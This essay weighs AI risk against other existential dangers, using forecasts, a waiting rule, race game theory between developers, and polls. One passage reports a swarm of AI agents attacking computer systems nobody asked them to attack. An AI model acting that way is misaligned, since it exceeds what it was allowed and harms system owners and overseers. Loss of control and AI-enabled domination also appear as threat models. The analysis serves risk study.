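Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, by cause. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports most of them:

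- AI that doesn't share human goals: 1 in 10
- engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
- dangers of human origin that nobody has foreseen: 1 in 30
- other dangers of human origin, such as nanotechnology or a permanent tyranny: 1 in 50
- nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage: 1 in 1,000 each
- natural pandemics: 1 in 10,000
- all other natural dangers: 1 in 10,000

In Ord's estimates, the causes other than AI add up to about 9%. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage contribute 0.3 percentage points of that. Over half comes from unforeseen dangers and the mixed group that includes nanotechnology, and it is hard to say whether AI would remove a danger that nobody has identified. Ord counts only extinction and collapses or tyrannies without recovery, so multiplying his figures by 1 − c would apply that factor twice.

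These estimates are one person's judgments after long study. Ord says each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by a reader who admired the book, calls even that margin of error surprisingly narrow and suggests some figures might be off by a factor of 10 to 50.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the organizers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers and for giving persuasive reasons.

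According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar breaks down the superforecasters' figures by cause. They thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 4%, followed by AI at 2.1% and pathogens at 1.8%. For extinction, they put AI first at 0.38%, then nuclear weapons at 0.074% and pathogens at 0.012%. Subtracting AI from their 1% total for extinction leaves about 0.6%, but the other named causes add up to only about 0.09%. The superforecasters may have feared something the organizers didn't ask about, or their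 answers to separate questions may be inconsistent.

The two groups disagreed far more about AI than about other dangers. Excluding AI, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at about 9% and the superforecasters at about 7%. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, and later events have not shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers to 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the groups about equally accurate.

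How the question is asked may matter as much as who answers it. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, since many of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a millionfold could still be large.

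In the tournament, people who thought AI was more dangerous also tended to think pathogens and nuclear weapons were more dangerous. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about all these risks has no new reason to accept the risk from AI. If their estimate of AI risk rises from 2% to 6% and their estimate of background risk rises from 1% to 3%, they still think AI is twice as dangerous as everything it could prevent.

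### Counting AI's danger only once

For humanity as a whole, the danger of an AI catastrophe is the price of launching AI, so it can't also be part of the background. Someone who includes it there is treating the danger of AI as a reason to build AI. (A single company is in a different position, since it can't stop its rivals from building theirs.)

This mistake is easy to make with published figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9%. About eight percentage points of that came from AI, so a person who quotes the 9% as the danger of a world without AI overstates that danger roughly ninefold. Blanco and colleagues' simulation can be misread in a similar way, because its random disasters include AI that turns against human goals.

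The next table shows each estimate with AI's share removed and the rest converted to a yearly hazard. It also shows the result of applying Binder's waiting rule to that hazard, assuming that AI risk falls by 10% a year and that a successful AI would end all the other dangers.

| Estimate | Risk from all causes | Risk without AI's share | Yearly hazard without AI's share | Acceptable AI risk | The same, if AI is wrongly counted as background |
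|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 17% | 9% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Metaculus, extinction by 2100 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Tournament experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% | 0.12% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
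| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 7% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The figures in the last two rows assume that every catastrophe is permanent. With an 80% chance of recovery, the acceptable AI risk in both rows falls to about 0.2%.

These estimates are all too low to justify a large gamble on AI. A hazard of 1% a year, which would justify an AI risk of 9%, is about eight times the highest hazard in the table. Someone who thinks civilization will probably collapse this century therefore either disagrees with all of these forecasters or uses "collapse" to mean something milder than what they forecast. A breakdown of governments and trade that killed one person in twenty would not count in any row of the table, but it would also be a weaker reason to risk extinction.

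The acceptable risk depends more on the pace of safety research than on which of the higher estimates is used. With Ord's figures, it is about 8% if AI risk falls by only 1% a year. If a successful AI would remove only a share s of the hazard h, only that share counts against waiting, so sh replaces h in the rule. If the AI would remove half the hazard, the acceptable risks in the table would roughly halve.

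AI risk is also harder to separate from other risks than the table suggests. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord doesn't say exactly what his 1 in 10 covers. It might or might not include people using AI as a weapon, or AI that upsets the balance between nuclear powers. A pathogen that terrorists design with AI could count as an AI catastrophe or as an engineered pandemic. If half of Ord's pandemic risk depended on AI, the risk without AI would be about 7%, not 9%.

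### Whether AI would make the other dangers smaller

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives the most favourable answer. It argues that a superintelligence with the right goals would, by definition, be powerful enough to end all further existential risks. But a definition can settle the value of s only on paper. It doesn't show whether the system people actually build would be able to stop a war, or whether governments would let it.

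There is a good case that AI could reduce the other dangers without removing them all. It could speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, spot an outbreak early and help design defences against asteroids. It might also help governments check one another's promises, which would make agreements on weapons easier to reach. If the dangers are independent, removing just one of them would justify an AI risk no larger than that danger in a now-or-never choice. On Ord's figures for the coming century, that limit would be 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for the existential danger from climate change, which Schmidt hoped AI would solve.

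Some ways of using AI to prevent one catastrophe could cause another. The same paper suggests that once almost anyone could build a deadly pathogen, preventing disaster might take universal surveillance or far better cooperation between countries. AI could make such surveillance cheap. But if a government used it to hold power forever, the result would be a permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

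AI can also add to each of these dangers. Tournament participants who feared AI named bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains among the ways it might kill people, while others replied that AI might also improve security. With pathogens, the attacker seems to have the advantage, because an attacker needs only one design that works, while defenders have to recognize the disease, test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, and AI speeds up only some of those steps.

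AI could make war more dangerous by speeding it up. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that armies have a strong incentive to let AI act without human approval, because waiting for a person to react puts them at a huge disadvantage. It cites reports that AI searched for targets in Gaza in 2024 partly without human supervision. If nuclear powers came to rely on similar systems, leaders would have less time to discover that an alarm was false.

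These harms may also come before the benefits, because helping someone misuse a known technique takes less ability than ending pandemics or war. If the models that Axios warned about, which could help people develop bioweapons, tripled Ord's non-AI hazard for ten years before stronger systems ended it, they would add nearly two percentage points of risk, offsetting about a fifth of the reduction that the stronger systems could bring.

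Before anyone builds the weaker systems, the extra danger is a reason not to build them. Once they exist, it becomes part of the risk of waiting to launch a stronger system, and it raises the acceptable risk from that system from 0.9% to 2.7%. But developers could also reduce the danger by restricting access to the weaker systems, without launching a stronger one.

Other dangers can also make AI more dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that war would make countries compete harder over technology and cooperate less on safety. People suffering badly from climate change might be desperate enough to try anything. Those most convinced that they need AI to rescue them might therefore be the least able to develop it safely, and estimates of AI risk should be higher for a collapsing world than for a calm one.

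The tournament gives a little evidence about AI's overall effect on the risk of extinction. In a survey afterwards, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that can replace human labour arrives by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, the same as each group's estimate of the total risk from all causes. If participants meant extinction from any cause, as the question was worded, they did not expect AI to make humanity safer this century. If they meant extinction from AI alone, they thought AI more dangerous than everything else combined, which superforecasters put at 0.6% and AI experts at 3%. Only some participants answered, and AI might reduce other risks enough after 2100 to make up for its own, but neither reading supports launching AI to improve humanity's chance of surviving this century.

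### Whether other remedies would do

The relevant background risk is what would remain after people had tried everything else. Suppose the risk is 50% and AI would halve it, which makes the now-or-never limit 33%. If other remedies would first cut the risk to 25%, and AI would halve what was left, the limit falls to 14%. If AI could prevent only disasters that other remedies would prevent anyway, the limit falls to zero.

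Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call building superintelligence "now or never" a false dichotomy. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to create AI as quickly as possible before concluding that making it safe was a separate and difficult task. Both still hope that people will build superintelligence one day, but they compare rushing ahead to jumping off a cliff because the altitude is making you uncomfortable. Until then, they recommend ordinary medical research, narrow-purpose AI systems, and preserving the brains of people who die so that later medicine might revive them.

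Their examples are about illness and ageing, and brain preservation is a speculative remedy, since nobody has ever revived a person preserved this way. The argument applies better to pandemics. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and checks on who can order dangerous DNA would all help, and a narrow AI system could design vaccines without being able to take over the world. Some of the benefits people expect from superintelligence are therefore no reason to risk building it. Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse the gamble even without these alternatives, because they think superintelligence built in a rush would kill everyone. But the alternatives could change the decision of someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10%.

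An accelerationist can answer that these remedies have had decades to work. Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since the 1960s and over the climate since the 1990s, and both dangers remain. Schmidt's complaint that people are not organized and Musk's complaint that even obvious waste is hard to cut come from similar experience. A long record of failure is good evidence that a danger won't go away by itself.

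But humanity's record of handling such dangers is mixed. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, an international agreement phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record gives little evidence about how people will handle new dangers. Engineered pandemics, the largest specific non-AI risk on Ord's list, are one example, and people have hardly begun to defend against them.

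The accelerationist answer is stronger when applied to AI safety itself. Someone who has watched institutions fail for decades may doubt that another ten years would make AI much safer, and under the waiting rule that doubt is a reason to accept more risk. But if the same institutions have to supervise the launch, their record is also a reason to expect a higher AI risk. Engineers might also make steady progress on safety while governments made none, since research doesn't require every country to agree.

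*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophical paper written partly in response to claims like Schmidt's, explains differently why these problems have lasted. Solving many of them would require large numbers of people, who habitually act in their own short-term interest, to behave differently. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time at a reasonable cost. The paper suggests that there may be no such solutions for even a very clever system to find.

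It also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have abilities suited to their own lives, so a system could far surpass people in some respects and still lack what it needs to end poverty. To find solutions that people have missed, a system would also need the freedom to set its own goals, including bad ones. If that is right, developers can't easily increase the share of other dangers that AI would remove without also increasing the risk from AI.

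Parts of the paper are now less convincing. It questions whether superintelligence is possible, partly because of the weaknesses of the AI systems of its time, and AI has advanced a great deal since. It also says that the climate damage from trying to build superintelligence could cause human extinction, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change from all sources.

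Its point about cooperation is stronger, but it applies to some dangers more than others. A good vaccine protects the person who takes it, so it can spread without much cooperation. Cheap clean energy would spread for the same reason. No invention ends the danger of nuclear war in this way, because each government would still have to trust its rivals enough to disarm, and a government with a working missile shield might be tempted to strike first.

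## When the expected doom is a rival's AI

A developer may think civilization is in danger mainly because a less careful rival is about to build powerful AI. Its own risky project can then look like a way to reduce the danger, because if it holds back, the world will get the rival's AI instead. But unlike the risk of an asteroid impact, this background risk depends on what the rival decides, which depends partly on what the rival expects the developer to do.

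### How one developer makes the argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, is a clear example. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise because, if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible developers could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

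The policy lets Anthropic justify a dangerous model partly by arguing that other developers' systems pose much of the danger anyway. When it makes this argument, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board must approve. These rules make it easier to check what the company assumes about its rivals.

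This is an argument against stopping alone, not for going as fast as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants the whole industry to slow down, though he admits a company in the lead also speeds up the field. He rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

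People who fear a rival's AI may fear that the rival will lose control of it, which would be a catastrophe for the rival too, or that the rival will keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Two developers who fear a loss of control have a reason to cooperate to prevent it, but if they fear being dominated, each has a reason to get ahead of the other.

### A game with two developers

Suppose that developer A cares only about humanity's survival, and believes its own AI would be safer than that of its rival, B. It estimates the chance of survival as follows:

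| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 98% | 70% |
| A rushes | 80% | 75% |

If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first, so the chance of survival is the average of 80% and 70%.

Let q be the probability that B rushes. Humanity's chance of survival, in percent, is 98 − 28q if A holds back and 80 − 5q if A rushes. Rushing is better only when

q > 18/23 ≈ 78%.

The limit is high because rushing gains only five percentage points if B rushes, but costs 18 if B would have held back.

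Suppose B reasons the same way but believes its own AI is safer. If each developer thinks the other is 70% likely to rush, both hold back and the chance of survival is 98%, better than either expected. If each thinks the other is 80% likely to rush, both rush and the chance drops to 75%. Both outcomes are stable, since neither developer would want to change its choice alone. In the second case, each will also feel it was right about the other, although both rushed only because they expected the other to.

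A can't treat the danger from B as a fixed background risk. When A holds back, that risk is 2% if B does too and 30% if B rushes. Someone who says there is a 30% chance of catastrophe "anyway" has assumed that B will rush.

The danger of a race would disappear if B cared only about survival and agreed that A's AI was safer. B would then hold back whatever A did, because rushing would lower the chance of survival from 98% to 70% if A held back, and from 80% to 75% if A rushed. A would have no reason to rush either. So a race between these two developers requires them to disagree about whose AI is safer, or to want to win for some reason other than survival.

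The figures also assume that whichever AI comes first will make the other harmless. If both AIs operated side by side with independent risks, the chance of survival when both rush would be only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. A should then hold back even if B is certain to rush. A's project reduces the danger only if its AI arrives first and stops B from using its own AI, and B might well regard being stopped as an attack.

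Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. The game above is a trust dilemma instead, because each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, cites researchers who think the real race is a trust dilemma too. They think racing makes loss of control and war between great powers so much more likely that holding back is in each state's own interest if the other does the same. Whether they are right depends partly on how much each side wants to win.

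### What rivals, information and enmity do

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of developers who care which team wins. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

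A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

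s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is above 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

The table shows the chance of a disaster in a race with μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, the most capable possible team's advantage over the least capable is twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
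|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Teams will cut precautions to catch up if they know they are weak, or to stay ahead if they know a rival is close behind. More rivals usually make the race more dangerous too, but going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1% when capability matters much more than precautions (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

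Enmity has a similar effect on A and B. Suppose A values B's success at 1 − e, where e is A's enmity toward B, and a developer that rushes alone always wins. If e is 0.2, A should rush if it thinks B is more than 41% likely to rush, down from 78% with no enmity. If e is above about 0.37, A should rush even if B is certain to hold back, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Rival governments may well have more enmity than this. In a May 2026 essay on the United States and China, Anthropic writes that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development". A government that agrees may want to win even if it thinks its rival's AI is perfectly safe. But its enmity would be close to 1 only if it thought a rival's success was nearly as bad as extinction, and a period of foreign dominance that later generations could end is not nearly as bad as extinction.

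### Racing without distrust

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, no team believes that its rivals are more reckless by nature. The same is true in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three equally careful labs developing AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' own joint interests would lengthen development to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%.

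The labs race because each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Removing the prize contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two levels of risk. Removing it after making each lab bear all the danger it adds closes less of the gap, and the average over both orders is 65%.

Gan again started from the AI Futures Project's figures, then set the strength of the contest so that labs raced at that speed. The model therefore shows only that labs could race this hard without distrusting one another's safety work, not that real labs race mainly for the prize. A developer that says reckless rivals leave it no choice may have the same commercial motive as everyone else.

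*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, pause and respond to each other over time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the game with A and B. If it is high, restraint is stable but racing is not.

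Greater worry about AI itself gives firms more reason to hold back, but if they become more worried about each other, they may race when they could have cooperated.

Even so, firms that care only about profit prefer restraint only when the danger is high. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, two equally advanced firms would do better by racing unless the risk of disaster was above about 10% a year. In the model, the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, so they would hold back at a lower risk if they also cared about the people it would kill.

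### When a government fears for its own survival

Binder pointed out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government threatened by nuclear war might face a hazard of 1% a year while the hazard for humanity is only 0.1%. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, that government will accept a 9% risk from AI, although humanity should accept only 1%. Everyone else bears the extra risk, including people who were never in danger from the war.

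A rival's AI can raise the government's limit much further. Suppose the government also sees a 10% chance each year that its rival will launch an AI with a 30% chance of killing everyone. This adds three percentage points to the yearly hazard and raises the acceptable risk from 9% to 29%, if the government's own AI would end both threats. If the rival notices that the government will now accept more risk, it has reason to raise its own limit too. The OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, quoted by Axios, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

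Binder also concluded that publishing a safety method can increase the total risk. People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, an effect called risk compensation. In this case, a threatened government may launch its AI sooner because it has a safer method.

Suppose AI risk is 15% today. The government with the 9% limit would wait about five years for the risk to fall that far. If researchers publish a method that cuts the risk to 8%, the government launches at once. This does no harm if it would otherwise have launched in five years at 9%. But suppose a peace agreement would have reduced its hazard to 0.1% in the third year. It would then have kept waiting until AI risk was down to 1%. The total risk to humanity, including other dangers during the longer wait, would have been less than 4%, so the new method has roughly doubled the risk.

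This is a weak reason to keep safety methods secret. A method that cut the risk below 1% would make an immediate launch acceptable for humanity as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms can keep pace with it and still make progress. Risk compensation is a problem mainly when a method makes AI safe enough for a frightened government to launch, but still too risky for everyone else.

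### Whether the careful developer really is careful

Rushing can reduce the danger only if the developer's own AI is safer than its rival's. If B's AI is safer, A lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 75% by joining the race. If A is 75% sure that its own AI is safer, it should rush only if it thinks B is at least 89% likely to rush. If A is only 50% sure, it should never rush.

Developers have obvious reasons to overrate their own care. Häggström worries that Amodei is prone to motivated reasoning and sees himself as a hero leading humanity along a narrow path. This is speculation about one man's character, and Amodei's own writing gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he discussed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents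 had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic may still be more careful than its rivals, but outsiders need better evidence than each company's opinion of itself.

### Whether an agreement can keep rivals back

Agreements and inspections can change what developers expect of each other, and they don't have to be perfect to make holding back the better choice. If an agreement left a 30% chance that B would rush, the chance of survival would be about 90% if A held back, compared with 79% if A rushed.

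Anthropic's policy already includes some promises of this kind. If the company has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can contain the risk, it will match their precautions and delay its own AI if necessary. But it expects to often lack the information to tell whether they can. Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this.

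Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other as the race goes on, and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. This supports more openness, although Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival's capability only to decide how many precautions to skip. Inspections are also less likely to cause this problem if they check precautions as well as capability.

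Existing agreements are weak. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and so does not slow the race in the model. Racing labs would face a 54% risk of catastrophe even if each had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, compared with 4% under the common rule on speed.

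Cooperation between the United States and China is even harder. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using talks between the two countries to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

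Many people assume that China would never slow its AI development. In a conversation transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), the podcaster Joe Rogan said that China would push ahead at full speed and that America would have to do the same. Thiel replied that China's rulers might hold AI back because they feared losing control of the country, though he was not at all sure. Neither man had evidence that would justify being 78% certain of a rival's plans.

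The best argument against restraint is that if an agreement fails, the careful side falls behind. In the original game, holding back while B rushes lowers A's chance of survival by only five percentage points. But Anthropic argues that responsible developers who fall behind also lose their ability to do safety research. If that loss reduced the chance of surviving B's AI from 70% to 60%, A should rush if it thought B was more than 55% likely to rush. Hostility between A and B would lower that threshold further.

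The longer the careful side takes to discover the cheating, the further behind it falls. If A could find out early enough to restart its own project and bring the chance of survival back up to 74%, it should hold back unless it was about 95% sure that B would cheat. B would also gain less from cheating, because it would soon face the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

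## What people who expect collapse say and do

The arguments so far lead to different predictions about people who expect collapse. They might be unusually willing to try a dangerous rescue, or unusually careful with what they have left. They might also give up and do nothing about any danger, including AI.

People who tolerate a danger that frightens others may have given up, or they may be gambling, accepting one danger to escape another. Gamblers will usually spend money or effort for the chance to escape, while people who have given up see no escape worth either. Evidence that pessimists tolerate more danger is therefore not enough to show that they would bet on AI.

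### Beliefs about how the world will end

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, compared people's expectations about the end of the world with their attitudes to particular threats. They first developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then published their hypotheses and analysis plan before surveying 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third of the people surveyed expected the world to end within their lifetime.

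The questionnaire measures five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Each respondent then answered questions about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included AI and disinformation.

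Respondents rated how severe the risk was, how much they would tolerate it despite its harmful effects, and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) quotes the three extreme actions from the paper: devoting 10% of US GDP to the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

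Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and UC Irvine describe the main results:

- People who expected the end soon saw the threats as more severe and gave more support to extreme action.
- So did people who thought humans would cause the end.
- People who thought a supernatural force would cause it gave less support to extreme action.
- People who felt they had some influence over the end were more willing to accept drastic measures.
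- People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, but also gave more support to extreme action.

Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime fear dangers like climate change, pandemics and AI more than others do, and "want to take costly action to stop them". Earlier research had suggested that such people care less about the future.

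Tolerance for AI risk seems to depend more on what people expect to happen after a collapse than on whether they expect one. Billet said people can live with threats that distress others if they believe their own actions matter and a utopia will follow. A secular version of this belief might be that today's institutions will collapse and AI will help build something better. Someone who believes that may well tolerate more AI risk because of the better future they expect.

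According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the threats were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. That 16% is what a single belief with a correlation of 0.4 would explain, which is a substantial link for a survey of attitudes. But the figure seems to cover all five beliefs together, and it leaves 84% of the variation to other causes. When someone expects the world to end is probably a weak predictor of how much risk they will tolerate.

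The survey asked how far respondents would put up with an existing threat and offered them nothing in return, so it did not measure AI risk tolerance. Being indifferent to the dangers of AI doesn't imply a willingness to accept them in exchange for a rescue, and even someone terrified of AI might accept them if the alternative seemed worse.

Support for extreme action is just as ambiguous. People who expect the end soon want something drastic, but their answers don't show whether they want to restrain AI or gamble on it. A respondent who had read about AI might imagine 10% of US GDP, roughly $3 trillion a year, paying for safety research, for inspectors to enforce a ban, or for a crash programme to build a protective AI before a rival builds a dangerous one. A government could use martial law to close data centres or to put the army in charge of running them.

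The first of these measures may not be extreme. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans what share of global income should go towards reducing the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought it received. In the same survey, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

Beliefs about the cause of the end fit the earlier formula for acceptable AI risk quite well, since a danger matters in that formula only to the extent that AI would remove it. If God has fixed the date, no technology can reduce the danger, and there is little reason to take risks to develop one. If humans are to blame, they might be able to stop. The respondents may not have reasoned this way, but the result suggests that people who are equally confident of doom can respond very differently, depending on whether they think anything would help.

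It is harder to explain why people who welcome the end would support extreme action to prevent a catastrophe. Billet and colleagues found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking accounted for this. Part of the reason may be the actions listed. Someone who hopes for a better world after this one might like overthrowing the social order for its own sake, whichever threat the question is about.

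These results are correlations, so some underlying trait could cause both the beliefs and the attitudes to risk. The random assignment doesn't rule this out, because it determined which threat people read about, not their beliefs about the end of the world.

The sample for AI is also small. About 280 people answered questions about technological risks, and roughly 80 of them would have expected the world to end in their lifetime. If about half of each group supported some measure, a gap of less than 13 percentage points between those 80 and the other 200 could easily be due to chance. The survey also had no question about building AI faster or slower.

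### Pessimism and AI in opinion polls

American polls from 2026 show a lot of pessimism and little demand for faster AI. In a February Vanderbilt University poll of 1,032 adults, 66% agreed that the country was on the wrong track, and 56% believed that its best days were behind it (Daily Record, *VU Unity Poll*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 51% were pessimistic about the future and 48% optimistic. In a July CNN poll, 67% were afraid or pessimistic about the country's future (Washington Examiner, *Majority of Americans ‘afraid or pessimistic’ about country’s future under Trump*, 2026). In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said AI development was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

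These headline figures don't reveal how the pessimists answered the question about AI, but they do set limits. If 67% of people are afraid or pessimistic about the country and 71% think AI is moving too fast, the share who hold both views must be at least

67 + 71 − 100 = 38%.

That is 57% of the pessimists. The two polls had different respondents and were taken two months apart, so the figure is approximate. Still, it is good evidence that most people who are gloomy about the country don't want AI to go faster.

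The poll can't show whether pessimism makes people more or less cautious about AI. At the extremes, its results could mean that every optimist but only 57% of the pessimists think AI is moving too fast, or that every pessimist but only 12% of the optimists do. To find out which is closer to the truth, a pollster would have to compare each person's answers to the two questions.

The Vanderbilt poll allows a rough comparison by age. Young people were much gloomier about the country than old people. Only 12% of those aged 18 to 29 were extremely proud to be American, compared with 41% of those aged 65 or older. Yet the two groups were almost equally likely to support regulating technology, at 56% and 58%. If pessimism made people want to take risks with AI, we might expect young people to support regulation much less. But they were also far more worried that AI would threaten their jobs, which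 could have offset such an effect.

A survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March comes closer to the comparison needed. It grouped people by how positive or negative they were, apparently about the effects of AI. Of those who were very negative, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of the very positive. This is unsurprising, since people who expect a technology to do harm usually want more control over it, and it provides little evidence about people who expect the harm to come from something else.

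Some of the very negative group held the opposite view, with 12% (about 35 people) saying the government had regulated AI too much, compared with 4% (about three people) of the very positive group. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, but they fit the earlier suggestion that people who distrust governments can be both pessimistic about the future and hostile to regulation.

Party affiliation complicates any such comparison. The CNN question was about the country's future under President Trump, so many of the pessimists were presumably Democrats who expected four bad years rather than the end of civilization. Democrats are also more supportive of regulating AI. In a later Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, conducted in June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Pessimists in 2026 could favour AI regulation because of their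 party, and the pattern might reverse under a Democratic president.

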